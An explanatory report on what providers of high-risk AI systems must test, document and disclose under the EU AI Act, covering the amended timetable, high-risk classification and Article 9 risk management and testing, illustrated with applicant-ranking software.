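# What providers of high-risk AI systems must test, document and disclose before release under the EU AI Act

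## The AI Act's product-safety model and its timetable

The EU AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission proposed it in 2021, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024 as Regulation (EU) 2024/1689. Its most detailed rules cover high-risk AI systems, meaning systems that could seriously harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights. Software that ranks job applicants is one example. A company will have to show that such a system meets a list of requirements before selling it or putting it to use in the EU.

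These duties do not apply yet. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus on AI, and moved the start to 2 December 2027 for some high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for the others. Many guides still give the old dates or wording. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's edition of the Act, shows each insertion and deletion in the text.

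The Act contains four classes of rule. It bans certain practices, such as social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces; the European Commission's *AI Act*, an online guide to the law, lists nine. It permits high-risk AI systems if they meet the requirements. It requires disclosure so that people know when they are talking to a chatbot or looking at a deepfake. And it has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task and be built into other companies' systems. One product can fall under several classes. For example, a chatbot that interviews and scores job applicants would be high-risk and would also have to make clear that it is a machine.

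### How the model works

The EU regulates high-risk AI systems in the same way as products such as lifts and toys. The legislator sets out what a product must achieve and leaves the design to the manufacturer. The manufacturer tests the product, assembles the evidence, signs a declaration that the product complies and affixes the CE mark. Some products also need an independent assessment. Public authorities inspect products on the market and can order a manufacturer to correct or withdraw them.

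Each of these elements reappears in the AI Act. Articles 8 to 15 contain the requirements, which mostly name a result. Article 15, for instance, requires "an appropriate level of accuracy" but gives no figure. The company shows that its system meets the requirements through a process the Act calls a conformity assessment. It then signs a declaration, which makes it legally responsible for compliance, and affixes the CE mark itself. Importers and distributors must check for the mark and the accompanying papers before they pass a system on. Market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that check products on the market, can demand the evidence afterwards.

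The AI Act also overlaps with the older product laws listed in its Annex I, including those on lifts and toys. For example, an AI safety component in a lift can fall under both the lift law and the AI Act. In that case, the company follows the lift law's assessment procedure, which also covers the AI requirements, and then issues one declaration and applies one CE mark.

No agency licenses each system under the AI Act. For most high-risk uses, the company does the assessment itself, and nobody outside it has to read the evidence before the first sale. By contrast, a pharmaceutical company must send its trial results to a regulator and may not sell the drug until the regulator has examined them and authorised it. Under Article 46 of the AI Act, a market surveillance authority may authorise a system for its national market before the assessment is complete, but only for a limited period and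 for exceptional reasons such as public security or the protection of life.

The AI Act's duties apply whether or not any harm occurs, and public authorities enforce them. Under liability law, by contrast, someone who has suffered a loss sues and must persuade a court that the defendant should pay. The Act leaves compensation to other laws. The European Commission argues that existing law gives too little protection because it is often impossible to find out why an AI system reached a decision, which makes it hard to tell whether someone lost out unfairly, for example in hiring. Without that explanation, an applicant has little evidence to take to court.

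This arrangement relies heavily on the company's own diligence. A drug regulator sees the evidence before any patient can buy the medicine, whereas a market surveillance authority may see the evidence for an AI system years after its release, if at all. The comparison with lifts is also imperfect, because the AI Act requires companies to control risks to fundamental rights as well as to physical safety. An engineer can measure the load at which a cable breaks, but there is no comparably settled way to measure whether a ranking of job applicants is fair.

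### Who is responsible, and from what moment

Suppose a company sells software that reads job applicants' CVs and application forms, scores each candidate against the job description and gives the recruiter a ranked list. The software runs on a language model that the company buys from another firm. Employers subscribe to the software and use it to decide whom to interview. Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, covers AI systems for recruitment, in particular those meant "to analyse and filter job applications, and to evaluate candidates". The European Commission also gives CV-sorting software as an example of a high-risk use.

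The ranking company is the provider. A provider is anyone who develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under their own name or trademark, whether for payment or free of charge. The ranking company remains the provider even though it buys the language model from another company, because the product carries the ranking company's name. A company in California that sells the software in the EU has the same duties as one in Lyon, and must also appoint a representative in the EU.

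An employer that uses the software is a deployer, meaning an organisation or person that uses an AI system under its own authority, other than for private purposes. The firm that sells the language model to the ranking company is also a provider, but of a general-purpose AI model, and its duties come from the part of the Act that covers those models.

Many of the provider's obligations depend on the system's intended purpose, which is the use the provider intends for it, including the context and conditions of use. The ranking company sets this purpose itself, but the definition covers sales material and sales statements as well as the instructions and the technical file. If the manual describes a tool for sorting job applications but the sales team pitches it to employers as a way of choosing whom to promote, promotion becomes part of the intended purpose, and the company has to test the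 software for that use too.

Two legal events trigger the provider's duties. "Placing on the market" is the first supply of an AI system for distribution or use on the EU market in the course of a commercial activity, even if the customer pays nothing. "Putting into service" is the supply of a system for first use, directly to a deployer or for the provider's own use. When the ranking company sells directly to its first employer, both events happen at the same time.

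A provider can put a system into service without placing it on the market. Suppose a supermarket chain has its own programmers write a tool that ranks job applicants for its personnel department. The chain supplies the tool to no other business, so it places nothing on the market, but it does put the tool into service for its own use and under its own name. The chain is therefore both provider and deployer, and has to complete the whole procedure before its recruiters use the tool to rank applicants. In this report, "release" means either event.

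Article 2 exempts research, testing and development before release, except for testing in real-world conditions. The Act's duties still affect development, because by the day of its first sale the ranking company must have the results of tests run during development.

### What the ranking company must do before its first sale

Once the duties apply, the company must complete nine steps before it sells the software. Most depend on the step before, though some will overlap in practice. The Act does not number them.

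1. Settle the intended purpose and check it against Article 6, which contains the test for whether a system is high-risk.
2. Set up the quality management system that Article 17 requires. This consists of written policies and procedures for design, testing, data and record-keeping, and it must make clear which managers and staff answer for what.
3. Identify the risks to health, safety and fundamental rights under Article 9, and design the software to reduce them. The design must also meet the requirements in Articles 10 to 15 on data, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.
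4. Test the software against metrics and thresholds that the company has fixed in advance.
5. Write the technical documentation, which is the file that shows authorities how the system complies, and the instructions for use, which go to employers.
6. Carry out the conformity assessment under Article 43. For recruitment software the company does this itself.
7. Draw up and sign the EU declaration of conformity under Article 47.
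8. Affix the CE mark, together with the company's name and contact address. Software that customers reach online carries a digital mark, which they must be able to find easily through the interface or a machine-readable code.
9. Register the company and the software in the EU database under Article 49.

The company may then sell without waiting for a reply. It must keep the technical documentation and the declaration for ten years after release, and hand over the evidence of compliance when an authority makes a reasoned request.

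### When the rules start to apply

An EU regulation becomes law when it enters into force, but people have to follow each provision only from its date of application. The AI Act has a general date of application, 2 August 2026, and a series of exceptions. FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), a chart from a privacy think tank, shows that the 2026 amendment did not change the general date.

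| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight bans on prohibited practices apply |
| 2 August 2025 | The rules on general-purpose AI models and on independent assessors apply |
| 2 August 2026 | The disclosure duties apply, along with everything that has no date of its own |
| 2 December 2026 | A ninth ban applies, on AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent or child sexual abuse material |
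| 2 December 2027 | The duties for high-risk uses in Annex III apply |
| 2 August 2028 | The duties for high-risk AI in products under Annex I apply |

The ranking company has until 2 December 2027 to comply, sixteen months longer than under the 2024 text. The deadline for products under Annex I moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that toys, lifts and medical devices still have to comply by the new date. The lawmakers said they delayed the deadlines because technical standards and national authorities were late. Separate transitional rules apply to systems already on the market when the duties begin.

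The change entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the Annex III duties would have begun. According to the Official Journal text of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), Parliament adopted its position on 16 June and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, took its decision on 29 June. The presidents of the two institutions signed the text on 8 July, and it was published in the Official Journal on 24 July. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, gives 29 May as the adoption date. That conflicts with both the Official Journal and the resolution itself, the European Parliament's *Vereinfachung der Umsetzung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), whose German text is dated 16 June.

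### Is conformity assessment already compulsory?

The wording of the postponement is puzzling. Chapter III of the Act, which contains the rules on high-risk systems, has five sections. Section 1 covers classification, Section 2 the requirements, Section 3 the duties of providers and deployers, and Section 4 notified bodies, the Act's term for independent assessors. Section 5 covers standards, conformity assessment, the declaration, the CE mark and registration.

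The amended Article 113 postpones only Sections 1, 2 and 3. Section 4 has applied since August 2025. Section 5 has no date of its own, so it has applied since the general date, 2 August 2026. Taken alone, that date would make the last four steps on the ranking company's list compulsory today. *AI Act including business registration requirement for Annex III high-risk AI systems*, an entry in Digital Policy Alert's database of digital regulation, records that the registration requirement "formally remains applicable" from 2 August 2026.

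Section 5 has almost no practical effect until the other sections start to apply. A system becomes high-risk only through Article 6, which is in Section 1. A conformity assessment demonstrates compliance with the requirements in Section 2, which do not bind anyone yet. Article 16, which obliges providers to undergo the assessment, sign the declaration, affix the mark and register, is in Section 3. The better reading is therefore that the ranking company does not have to take any of these steps before 2 December 2027, and that a maker of high-risk AI components for lifts does not have to take them before 2 August 2028.

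This is an inference from the structure of the Act, and a strict reader could dispute it, because Articles 47 and 49 themselves require the provider to sign a declaration and to register, independently of Article 16. But both articles concern high-risk AI systems, and no system has that status until Article 6 applies. The stated aim of the postponement also supports this reading. In recital 40 of the amendment, the European Parliament and Council explain that they wanted to spare companies the cost of complying before standards and authorities were ready. A duty to assess systems now, against requirements that do not yet apply, would defeat that aim.

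The early start of Section 5 matters more to public bodies and assessors. The Commission can already adopt common specifications under Article 41, which are technical rules to use if standards are not delivered. Notified bodies that now assess products such as lifts and medical devices have until 28 January 2028 to apply for designation under the AI Act, about six months before the duties for those products begin.

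## Which systems count as high-risk

Article 6 of the AI Act sets out two tests for whether an AI system is high-risk. The first applies to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as lifts and medical devices. The second applies to AI for certain sensitive uses, such as hiring and credit scoring. Even a system with simple technology is high-risk if it meets either test.

To count as high-risk, software must first be an AI system, which Article 3 defines as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. A program that follows a programmer's rule to reject every applicant without a driving licence makes no such inference, so it would normally fall outside the Act.

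Providers classify their own systems, and market surveillance authorities can check the result later. Article 6 required the European Commission to publish guidelines with practical examples by 2 February 2026, but the Commission missed that date and published a draft, *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), on 19 May. According to Secure Privacy, a vendor of compliance software, the Commission extended the consultation to 23 July and planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year. The examples may therefore change. Authorities are likely to start from the final guidelines, but these will not be binding, because only the Court of Justice of the EU can settle what the Act means.

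### AI in regulated products

Under Article 6(1), an AI system is high-risk if it meets both of these conditions:

- It is itself a product under one of the laws in Annex I, or it is a safety component of such a product.
- That law requires a third-party conformity assessment of the product, meaning an assessment by an independent body, before release.

Software that examines scans for signs of cancer can meet both conditions. It is a medical device in its own right, and the law on medical devices normally requires a notified body to assess it. The European Commission points out that AI supplied as a software update, an add-on or a remote service, rather than inside a physical product, can also be high-risk.

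The second condition is harder to apply when the product law lets manufacturers choose between self-assessment and third-party assessment. The law on toys, for example, lets manufacturers assess certain toys themselves if they follow harmonised standards, which are European technical standards made at the Commission's request. In the Commission's view, such a toy still counts as a product that requires third-party assessment, so a manufacturer cannot avoid the high-risk classification by choosing self-assessment. A recital in the 2025 toy regulation supports this reading. The European Parliament and Council clarified in the 2026 amendment that manufacturers do not lose the option of self-assessment just because their product contains high-risk AI.

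The amendment also narrowed the second condition. Under the new Article 6(1c), a third-party assessment does not count if the product law requires it solely because of risks unrelated to health and safety. A wireless device that needs an outside assessment only because it might interfere with other radio signals is therefore not in the class.

### What counts as a safety component

Under Article 3(14), a component is a safety component if it has a safety function or if its failure or malfunction endangers property or people's health and safety. A camera system that stops a factory robot when someone walks too close meets the first condition. A lane-keeping system that a carmaker sells as a comfort feature meets the second, because a fault could steer the car into a collision.

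The 2024 text did not define "safety function". The European Parliament and Council explained in recital 7 of the amendment that this left providers unsure and risked making too many systems high-risk. Under the amended definition, a component has a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to property or to people's health and safety. The second test, about dangerous failures, remains. Two new paragraphs in Article 6 add detail:

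- **Article 6(1a)** excludes AI that serves solely non-safety aspects of user assistance, performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control.
- **Article 6(1b)** overrides that exclusion for any AI system whose failure or malfunction would endanger health and safety.

Suppose a lift manufacturer uses AI to time the closing of the doors so that passengers wait less. Article 6(1b) makes the AI a safety component because the doors could close on a passenger if it misjudges the timing. This applies even though its purpose is efficiency, which Article 6(1a) appears to exclude. Lifts also need a notified body's assessment under the lift law, so the door system is high-risk. The Commission uses a similar example in its draft.

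The same reasoning can classify two features of one heating appliance differently. AI that adjusts combustion to save gas is a safety component if a fault could produce carbon monoxide or start a fire. AI that learns when the household is at home and sets the heating schedule is not a safety component, as long as the worst result of a fault is a cold room or a higher bill.

The two tests call for different evidence. An authority would read the provider's instructions, technical documentation and sales material to decide whether a component has a safety function. It would study the design and what happens when parts of it go wrong to decide whether the component's failure is dangerous. The provider has much less control over the result of the second test. "Failure" includes wrong outputs, late responses, gradual loss of accuracy and complete breakdown. The Commission requires more than a theoretical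 possibility of danger and excludes purely financial loss, damage to reputation and inconvenience.

The new wording leaves a gap for features that endanger only property. Article 3(14) still covers danger to property, but Article 6(1b) mentions only health and safety. A convenience feature that could damage property without hurting anyone may therefore fall under the exclusion in Article 6(1a). The text does not settle which provision prevails.

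### Why machinery moved to Section B

Annex I has two sections, which lead to different duties. Section A includes the laws on toys, lifts, medical devices and gas appliances. High-risk AI in these products must meet the AI Act's requirements, but the Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify where those requirements can be limited because product law already gives equal protection. Section B includes the laws on cars, aircraft and trains. Article 6(1) still determines which AI in these products is high-risk, but most of the AI Act does not apply. Instead, the EU writes matching requirements into each sector's law.

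The 2026 amendment moved machinery from Section A to Section B because, according to recital 42, manufacturers might otherwise face overlapping rules under the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation, the EU's safety law for machines. The camera system that stops a factory robot can still be high-risk, but its manufacturer's duties will come from the Machinery Regulation. The Commission must add AI requirements to that regulation, and they must apply by 2 August 2028. If the Commission is late, some machines will contain AI that is formally high-risk but has no AI-specific requirements.

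The draft guidelines predate this change. Their machinery examples still help with classification, but not with working out which duties follow.

### The eight areas in Annex III

Article 6(2) makes a system high-risk if its intended purpose includes one of the uses in Annex III. The annex groups these uses into eight areas. The table gives one use from each.

| Area | Example of a high-risk use |
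|---|---|
| Biometrics | Identifying people in a crowd by comparing their faces with a database |
| Critical infrastructure | Monitoring pressure in a public water network to prevent dangerous failures |
| Education and vocational training | Deciding which applicants a university admits |
| Employment | Ranking job applicants |
| Essential private and public services | Working out a person's credit score |
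| Law enforcement | Evaluating the reliability of evidence in a criminal investigation |
| Migration, asylum and border control | Helping officials to examine asylum applications |
| Justice and democratic processes | Helping a judge to research the law and apply it to a case |

Using an AI system in one of these areas does not by itself make it high-risk. For example, a border gate that compares a traveller's face with their passport photo uses biometrics, but only to confirm that the traveller is the passport's holder, so the European Commission does not treat it as high-risk under the biometrics heading. If the gate also compares the face with a criminal database, it becomes a remote identification system, which is on the list.

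The same technology can be high-risk in one product and not in another. Software that an employment agency uses to match candidates with vacancies is high-risk, because it affects which candidates employers see. If a jobseeker uses similar software to find suitable vacancies, and only the jobseeker sees the results, the Commission places it outside Annex III.

A system on the high-risk list remains high-risk even if a person makes the final decision. For example, a provider of software that ranks job applicants cannot avoid the high-risk class by telling recruiters to review every ranking, because human oversight is itself one of the requirements for high-risk systems.

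The list is exhaustive, but the Commission can add uses through delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation. Each new use must fall within one of the eight existing areas and carry at least as much risk as the uses already listed. The Commission can also remove uses that no longer pose a significant risk.

### The exemption in Article 6(3)

Some software has a use on the list but only a minor part in it. Article 6(3) exempts such a system if it does not pose a significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". The system must meet at least one of four conditions:

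- **It performs a narrow procedural task.** Software that sorts school applications by the year group they are for can qualify. Software that marks documents as "useful" or "less useful" does not, because it makes a judgement about them.
- **It improves the result of finished human work.** A writing assistant can polish a promotion report after the manager has settled the rating and the reasons. It cannot suggest a different rating.
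- **It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them.** A tool can point out that a teacher's latest grades look inconsistent with earlier ones. A person must properly review the finding before anyone changes a grade.
- **It performs a preparatory task.** Software can find the legal provisions that an official needs for a benefits claim. If it recommends how to decide the claim, the task is no longer preparatory.

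The exemption applies only to the uses in Annex III, so a lift manufacturer cannot rely on it. The Commission says that a provider whose system meets one of the conditions does not have to separately assess whether the risk is significant. But it also says that providers must read the conditions narrowly, because the exemption removes protections for fundamental rights, and must interpret them in light of the general test about influencing decisions. So a provider that relies on a condition should still be able to explain why its system does not affect the substance of the decision.

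#### Profiling always counts as high-risk

A system on the Annex III list loses the exemption if it profiles people. The AI Act uses the definition of profiling in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Profiling is the automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their performance at work, health, reliability or behaviour. For example, predicting from people's records how well they would do a job is profiling, but simply sorting them by age or height is not necessarily profiling.

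A system can be high-risk because it profiles people other than the subjects of the original decision. In one of the Commission's examples, an employer uses an AI tool to detect departures from its usual hiring decisions. The tool also evaluates the personal characteristics of the recruiters who conducted the interviews. This is profiling, so the tool is high-risk, even though a check on past patterns could otherwise qualify for the exemption.

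#### The provider must write down its reasoning

A provider that relies on the exemption must document its assessment before release and give it to an authority on request. It must also register the system in the EU database. The Commission expects the assessment to cover four points:

1. the system's intended purpose
2. why that purpose falls under Annex III
3. which condition of the exemption applies, and why
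4. why the system does not profile anyone.

No authority has to approve the assessment before the provider starts selling. An authority that later disagrees can order the provider to meet the high-risk requirements, and can impose a fine if it finds that the provider misclassified the system to avoid them.

Providers also cannot avoid high-risk classification by dividing a product into small parts. The Commission treats several AI components as one system if their joint output materially influences a decision about a person. This includes sets of AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks by taking a series of actions. An agent that collects CVs and passes them to another agent that ranks the applicants is part of a high-risk system, even if it looks harmless alone.

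### Applicant-ranking software and CV tools

The ranking company's software is clearly high-risk. Annex III lists recruitment, and one of the European Commission's examples is a tool that compares CVs with job descriptions and gives recruiters a "top 5". Recruiters can override that ranking, but it remains a main input to their decision. The company's software also evaluates how well each applicant suits the job, which is profiling, so the company would lose the exemption even if it could show that recruiters often ignored the scores.

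If the company also sells a separate tool that only copies names, dates and qualifications from CVs into a standard layout, that tool can be exempt. The Commission gives a closely matching example, software that organises information from CVs in a database for recruiters to search. In its draft, the Commission calls this a narrow procedural task but cites the paragraph on preparatory tasks. Meeting one condition is enough, so the error does not change the result, but a careful provider would explain how its tool meets both conditions.

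A reformatting tool may not need the exemption. The Commission suggests in its draft guidelines that software displaying an applicant's unaltered employment history may fall outside Annex III, in which case the provider would not have to document an assessment or register the tool. Until the Commission settles this in the final guidelines, documenting an assessment is safer, and it should not take long for such a simple tool.

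Small changes to a product can change whether it is high-risk. The reformatting tool becomes high-risk if it starts putting the most suitable CVs at the top. The Commission would exempt software that turns a recruiter's list of tasks and required skills into a finished job description, but not software that chooses the required skills itself, because those choices affect who can get the job.

### A general chatbot used to judge staff

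A manager might paste a year of an employee's emails into a general chatbot and ask how well the employee is performing. Annex III covers this use because it includes AI systems for monitoring and evaluating workers' performance and behaviour. But whether a system is high-risk depends on its intended purpose, and the chatbot's provider may never have planned for staff appraisals.

The European Commission would look at everything the provider has published about the chatbot. If the provider presents it as suitable for almost any task and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission treats those uses as part of the intended purpose, particularly when they are feasible and foreseeable. A ban in the terms of service is not enough to exclude a use such as writing appraisals if the provider's advertisements show managers using the chatbot for it.

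A court could reject the Commission's reading, which fits the aim of the Act better than the wording. The Act defines intended purpose as the use that the provider specifies in its materials, and a provider that never mentions appraisals has arguably not specified them. The Act also has a separate term, "reasonably foreseeable misuse", for uses outside the intended purpose. On the Commission's reading, many general chatbots would be high-risk unless their providers excluded every use in Annex III. If only specified uses counted, however, a provider could earn money from high-risk uses and avoid the high-risk rules by keeping its marketing vague.

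If the provider has excluded appraisals clearly and consistently, the chatbot is not high-risk as sold. Under Article 25, however, the deployer, here the employer, takes on the duties of a provider if it changes the system's intended purpose so that the system becomes high-risk. An employer that gives all its managers a standard prompt for scoring staff comes close to changing the purpose in this way. It is much less clear whether one manager's improvised question has the same effect. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25.

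### Why a general-purpose AI model is not itself high-risk

Article 6 classifies AI systems, and a general-purpose AI model becomes a system only when someone adds other components, such as a user interface. The model also has no single intended purpose to compare with Annex III. The applicant-ranking software and an app that writes birthday poems might both use the same language model, but only the ranking software is high-risk.

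A more capable model does not become high-risk either. Instead, the Act gives model providers their own duties. Under Article 53, they must:

- keep technical documentation for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models
- give information to companies that build the model into their systems
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law
- publish a summary of the content used to train the model.

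Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model has what the Act calls systemic risk. The Act uses this term for the most capable models, whose effects could spread widely across the EU, and presumes that a model qualifies if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations, a measure of computation. Under Article 55, providers of these models must also evaluate them, including by trying to make them misbehave. They must also reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattacks.

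The ranking company must show that its own software meets the high-risk requirements, even if its model supplier fully complies with the rules for models. A firm that sells both a model and a high-risk system built on it must meet both sets of requirements.

### How uncertain classification is in practice

The ranking software is easy to classify, but many systems are not. The best-known attempt to measure this difficulty is *Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective* (2023) by appliedAI, a German organisation that helps companies adopt AI. The study covered more than 100 AI systems for business functions such as personnel and production. appliedAI classified 18% as high-risk and 42% as low-risk, and could not classify the remaining 40%. The share of high-risk systems in the sample could therefore be anywhere from 18% to 58%. The study discusses unclear cases in critical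 infrastructure, employment and law enforcement.

These figures are a poor guide to the current law because the researchers worked from drafts of the Act. The appliedAI Institute for Europe acknowledges in notes to its *Risk Classification Database* that the analysis did not consider the Article 6(3) exemption. The systems came mainly from industry, with a bias towards Germany and the EU. Some cases were unclear because the researchers lacked product details that a provider classifying its own system would have.

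A newer study, the appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risky Business or Safe Bets?*, used the final 2024 Act but was finished before the draft guidelines appeared. The researchers collected public descriptions of 2,451 AI uses from 628 German startups. A language model helped classify them, and legal experts reviewed the results. The researchers could not reach a conclusion for 69 startups (11%). They classified 142 of the other 559 (25.4%) as high-risk. The high-risk share of the full sample is between 23% and 34%, depending on how many of the undecided startups are high-risk.

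The appliedAI Institute for Europe contrasts its result with the Commission's 2021 estimate that 5% to 15% of AI applications would be high-risk. The two figures measure different things, because the researchers counted startups rather than applications and classified each startup by its riskiest use. A startup with one high-risk product and five harmless ones therefore counts as high-risk. The study gives good reason to expect that many young AI companies will have at least one high-risk product, but it does not show that a quarter of AI applications are high-risk.

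The fall in unclear cases from 40% to 11% is also weak evidence that the law has become easier to apply, because the two studies used different samples and methods. The later researchers still found that classification often depended on how a customer would use the system, or on technical details missing from public descriptions. A provider can find out the technical details of its own product but has less control over how customers use it, so its instructions and sales material need to describe the intended purpose precisely.

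## Finding and testing risks before release

Once a provider has decided what its high-risk AI system is for, it must find the risks, reduce them and test the result. Article 9 of the AI Act requires a documented process for this, called a risk management system, which starts during development and continues for as long as the AI system is in use.

Article 9 covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, but not commercial risks such as losing customers. The Act defines risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity. For the company that sells applicant-ranking software, the main risks are that the software discriminates or shuts suitable people out of jobs for no good reason.

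### The steps in Article 9

Article 9(2) sets out four steps, which the provider has to review and update regularly:

1. Identify and analyse the known and reasonably foreseeable risks of using the system for its intended purpose. The ranking software might give lower scores to applicants with gaps in their employment, which would put many mothers at a disadvantage.
2. Estimate and evaluate the risks, both in intended use and in reasonably foreseeable misuse. The company would measure how far a gap lowers a score and how often that costs an applicant an interview.
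3. Evaluate any other risks that emerge from data collected after release. A new product has no such data, so this step matters mainly for later versions.
4. Adopt measures against the risks.

The provider then has to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

The Act is unclear about whether providers must reduce the risks of misuse. Article 9(2)(d) requires measures only against risks identified in intended use, so a provider could argue that it must evaluate the risks of misuse but need not reduce them. But Article 9(5) requires providers to eliminate or reduce the risks "identified and evaluated" under all of Article 9(2), including those from misuse. A careful provider would follow Article 9(5).

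Article 9(3) only requires providers to deal with risks that they can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. For example, the ranking company is not responsible for a manager's prejudice at the interview. But many risks still count, because a provider can reduce them at least slightly by warning users. Providers must also consider whether the system is likely to harm people under 18 or other vulnerable groups. For example, an employer might use the software to rank 16-year-old apprenticeship applicants, whose CVs contain hardly any work experience.

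The Act does not tell providers how to search for risks. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, offer a toolkit for recruitment software built on another firm's language model. They worked with developers and compliance staff at the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo to turn Articles 9 to 15 and Annex IV into 94 checklist items and 488 questions. They suggest looking for discrimination by comparing scores across demographic and language groups and by testing the software on invented applicants with varied profiles. A provider can also remove one item at a time from a CV and see how the score changes. The researchers have not yet evaluated the toolkit empirically, so it is not known whether it helps companies find more risks.

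Estimating a risk is harder than identifying it. In a non-binding guide to Article 9, Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), advises providers to multiply a harm's probability by its impact. The calculation is simple, but the result depends on the numbers the provider chooses. On scales of one to five, a rare but devastating harm (1 × 5) scores the same as a frequent but trivial one (5 × 1). The Act refers only to a "combination" of probability and severity. According to *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026), the EU has presented no specific method for calculating risk in either its original impact assessment or its recent guidelines.

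Some providers already manage risks under other EU laws, such as the one on medical devices. Article 9(10) lets them add the AI risks to their existing procedures. The European Parliament and Council want the Commission to publish guidelines on this for products under Annex I by 1 August 2027.

### Intended use, foreseeable misuse and residual risk

Intended use is use that matches the system's intended purpose, including the provider's conditions of use. Reasonably foreseeable misuse is use outside that purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour or interaction with other systems, including other AI systems. The Act does not define residual risk, but in risk management the term means the risk that remains after the provider has taken measures to reduce it.

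Suppose the ranking company's instructions tell recruiters to read every application before rejecting it.

| Situation | Category |
|---|---|
| A recruiter follows the instructions, but the software underrates foreign qualifications | Risk in intended use |
| A recruiter with 400 applications rejects everyone who scores below 60 without opening their CVs | Foreseeable misuse |
| An employer connects the software to an email tool that automatically rejects low scorers | Foreseeable misuse through another system |
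| An employer uses the software to decide which staff to make redundant | Foreseeable misuse, or intended use if the company's sales material suggests it |
| After the company has corrected the problem with foreign qualifications, the software still slightly underrates some of them | Residual risk |

The company cannot remove a risk from its assessment by forbidding the behaviour that causes it. Recruiters are instructed to read every application, so relying on the scores alone is misuse, but it is still foreseeable because saving time is the main reason to buy ranking software. The company therefore has to estimate how many suitable applicants would lose out if recruiters did this.

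Providers must judge both the residual risk from each hazard and the overall residual risk of the system. The overall judgement matters because several small disadvantages can fall on the same person. An applicant with a foreign degree, a career gap and an unusual CV layout might lose a few points for each and miss the shortlist, even though no single deduction would have kept them off it.

### The order in which measures must come

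Article 9(5) sets an order of priority for reducing risks:

1. Eliminate or reduce the risk through design and development, as far as technically feasible. The ranking company could stop the software from using career gaps in its scores.
2. Where appropriate, add controls for risks that the provider cannot eliminate. The software could send any CV that it fails to read properly to a recruiter without a score.
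3. Give deployers the information they need and, where appropriate, training. The company could tell employers that it has not tested the software on CVs in Greek.

A provider cannot rely on a warning when a design change is feasible. The provider also has to consider how much knowledge and training it can expect deployers to have. A small business that hires twice a year may need stronger built-in protections than a recruitment agency.

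One measure can interfere with another. For example, deleting names from CVs may reduce discrimination but makes it harder to check whether the software treats ethnic groups equally. Article 9(4) requires providers to consider such interactions and find an appropriate balance.

AESIA's guide gives providers more freedom than the wording of Article 9 seems to allow. It lets them choose measures in proportion to the risk, the impact on their organisation and the cost, whereas Article 9(5) requires reduction "in as far as technically feasible" and does not mention cost. The guide also lists ways of handling a risk without reducing it, including accepting it or transferring it through insurance. Insurance does not make discrimination against an applicant less likely, even if it protects the company's finances. AESIA does say that risks to health, safety and fundamental rights need special attention,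 but a provider that justified its measures by cost alone would have a weak argument.

### Testing against thresholds fixed in advance

Article 9 requires tests as well as procedures. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2025) separates controls, such as policies and records, from tests, which measure how a system behaves. The ranking company could have an excellent anti-discrimination policy and still sell software that discriminates, and only a test would reveal the discrimination.

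Providers must test a high-risk AI system to choose the best measures against its risks and to check that it performs consistently and meets the requirements in Articles 8 to 15. They can test at any point in development but must do so before release. Article 9(8) also requires them to test against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's intended purpose, so they must decide in advance what to measure and what result the system has to achieve.

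Suppose the ranking company wants to know whether applicants' names affect the shortlist. It creates 1,000 pairs of CVs that are identical except for the name, and decides before testing that the name may change the outcome in at most 1% of pairs. The name changes the outcome in 18 pairs, or 1.8%, so the software fails. If the company had not fixed the limit in advance, it could have decided that 2% was good enough, switched to a metric that made the software look better, such as the average difference in scores, or left out the occupation with the worst results.

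Choosing the test after seeing the results also makes a lucky pass more likely. Suppose an unacceptable system has a 10% chance of passing any one test by luck. If the provider runs ten independent tests and reports only the best result, the chance of at least one pass is 1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 65%.

The Act does not define a "probabilistic" threshold. One sensible reading is that the provider should allow for chance in the test results. If the name had changed the outcome in 8 of the 1,000 pairs, the measured rate would be 0.8%, but the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.3% to 1.6%. To be confident that the true rate was below 1%, a company would need to test more pairs or measure a lower rate.

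A company whose software fails may improve it and test again. But if it keeps using the same 1,000 pairs of CVs, the software may end up doing well on those pairs and badly on other CVs, so the company should keep some test data in reserve. The technical documentation must include dated and signed test reports, which can help an authority check whether the company set the threshold before it had the result.

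A threshold fixed in advance can still be too lenient. The ranking company, for example, could have chosen 10%. Specialists have not settled how to choose the figure. A presentation on AI risk management published by Standard Norge, Norway's standards organisation, lists which metrics to use and which thresholds to set among the remaining questions.

### Testing in a regulatory sandbox

The ranking company can do much of its testing in its own offices, with invented CVs or real ones that the GDPR allows it to use. The AI Act does not require an authority's permission for this. If the company wants official guidance, it can apply to an AI regulatory sandbox, a programme in which providers develop and test systems under an authority's supervision before release.

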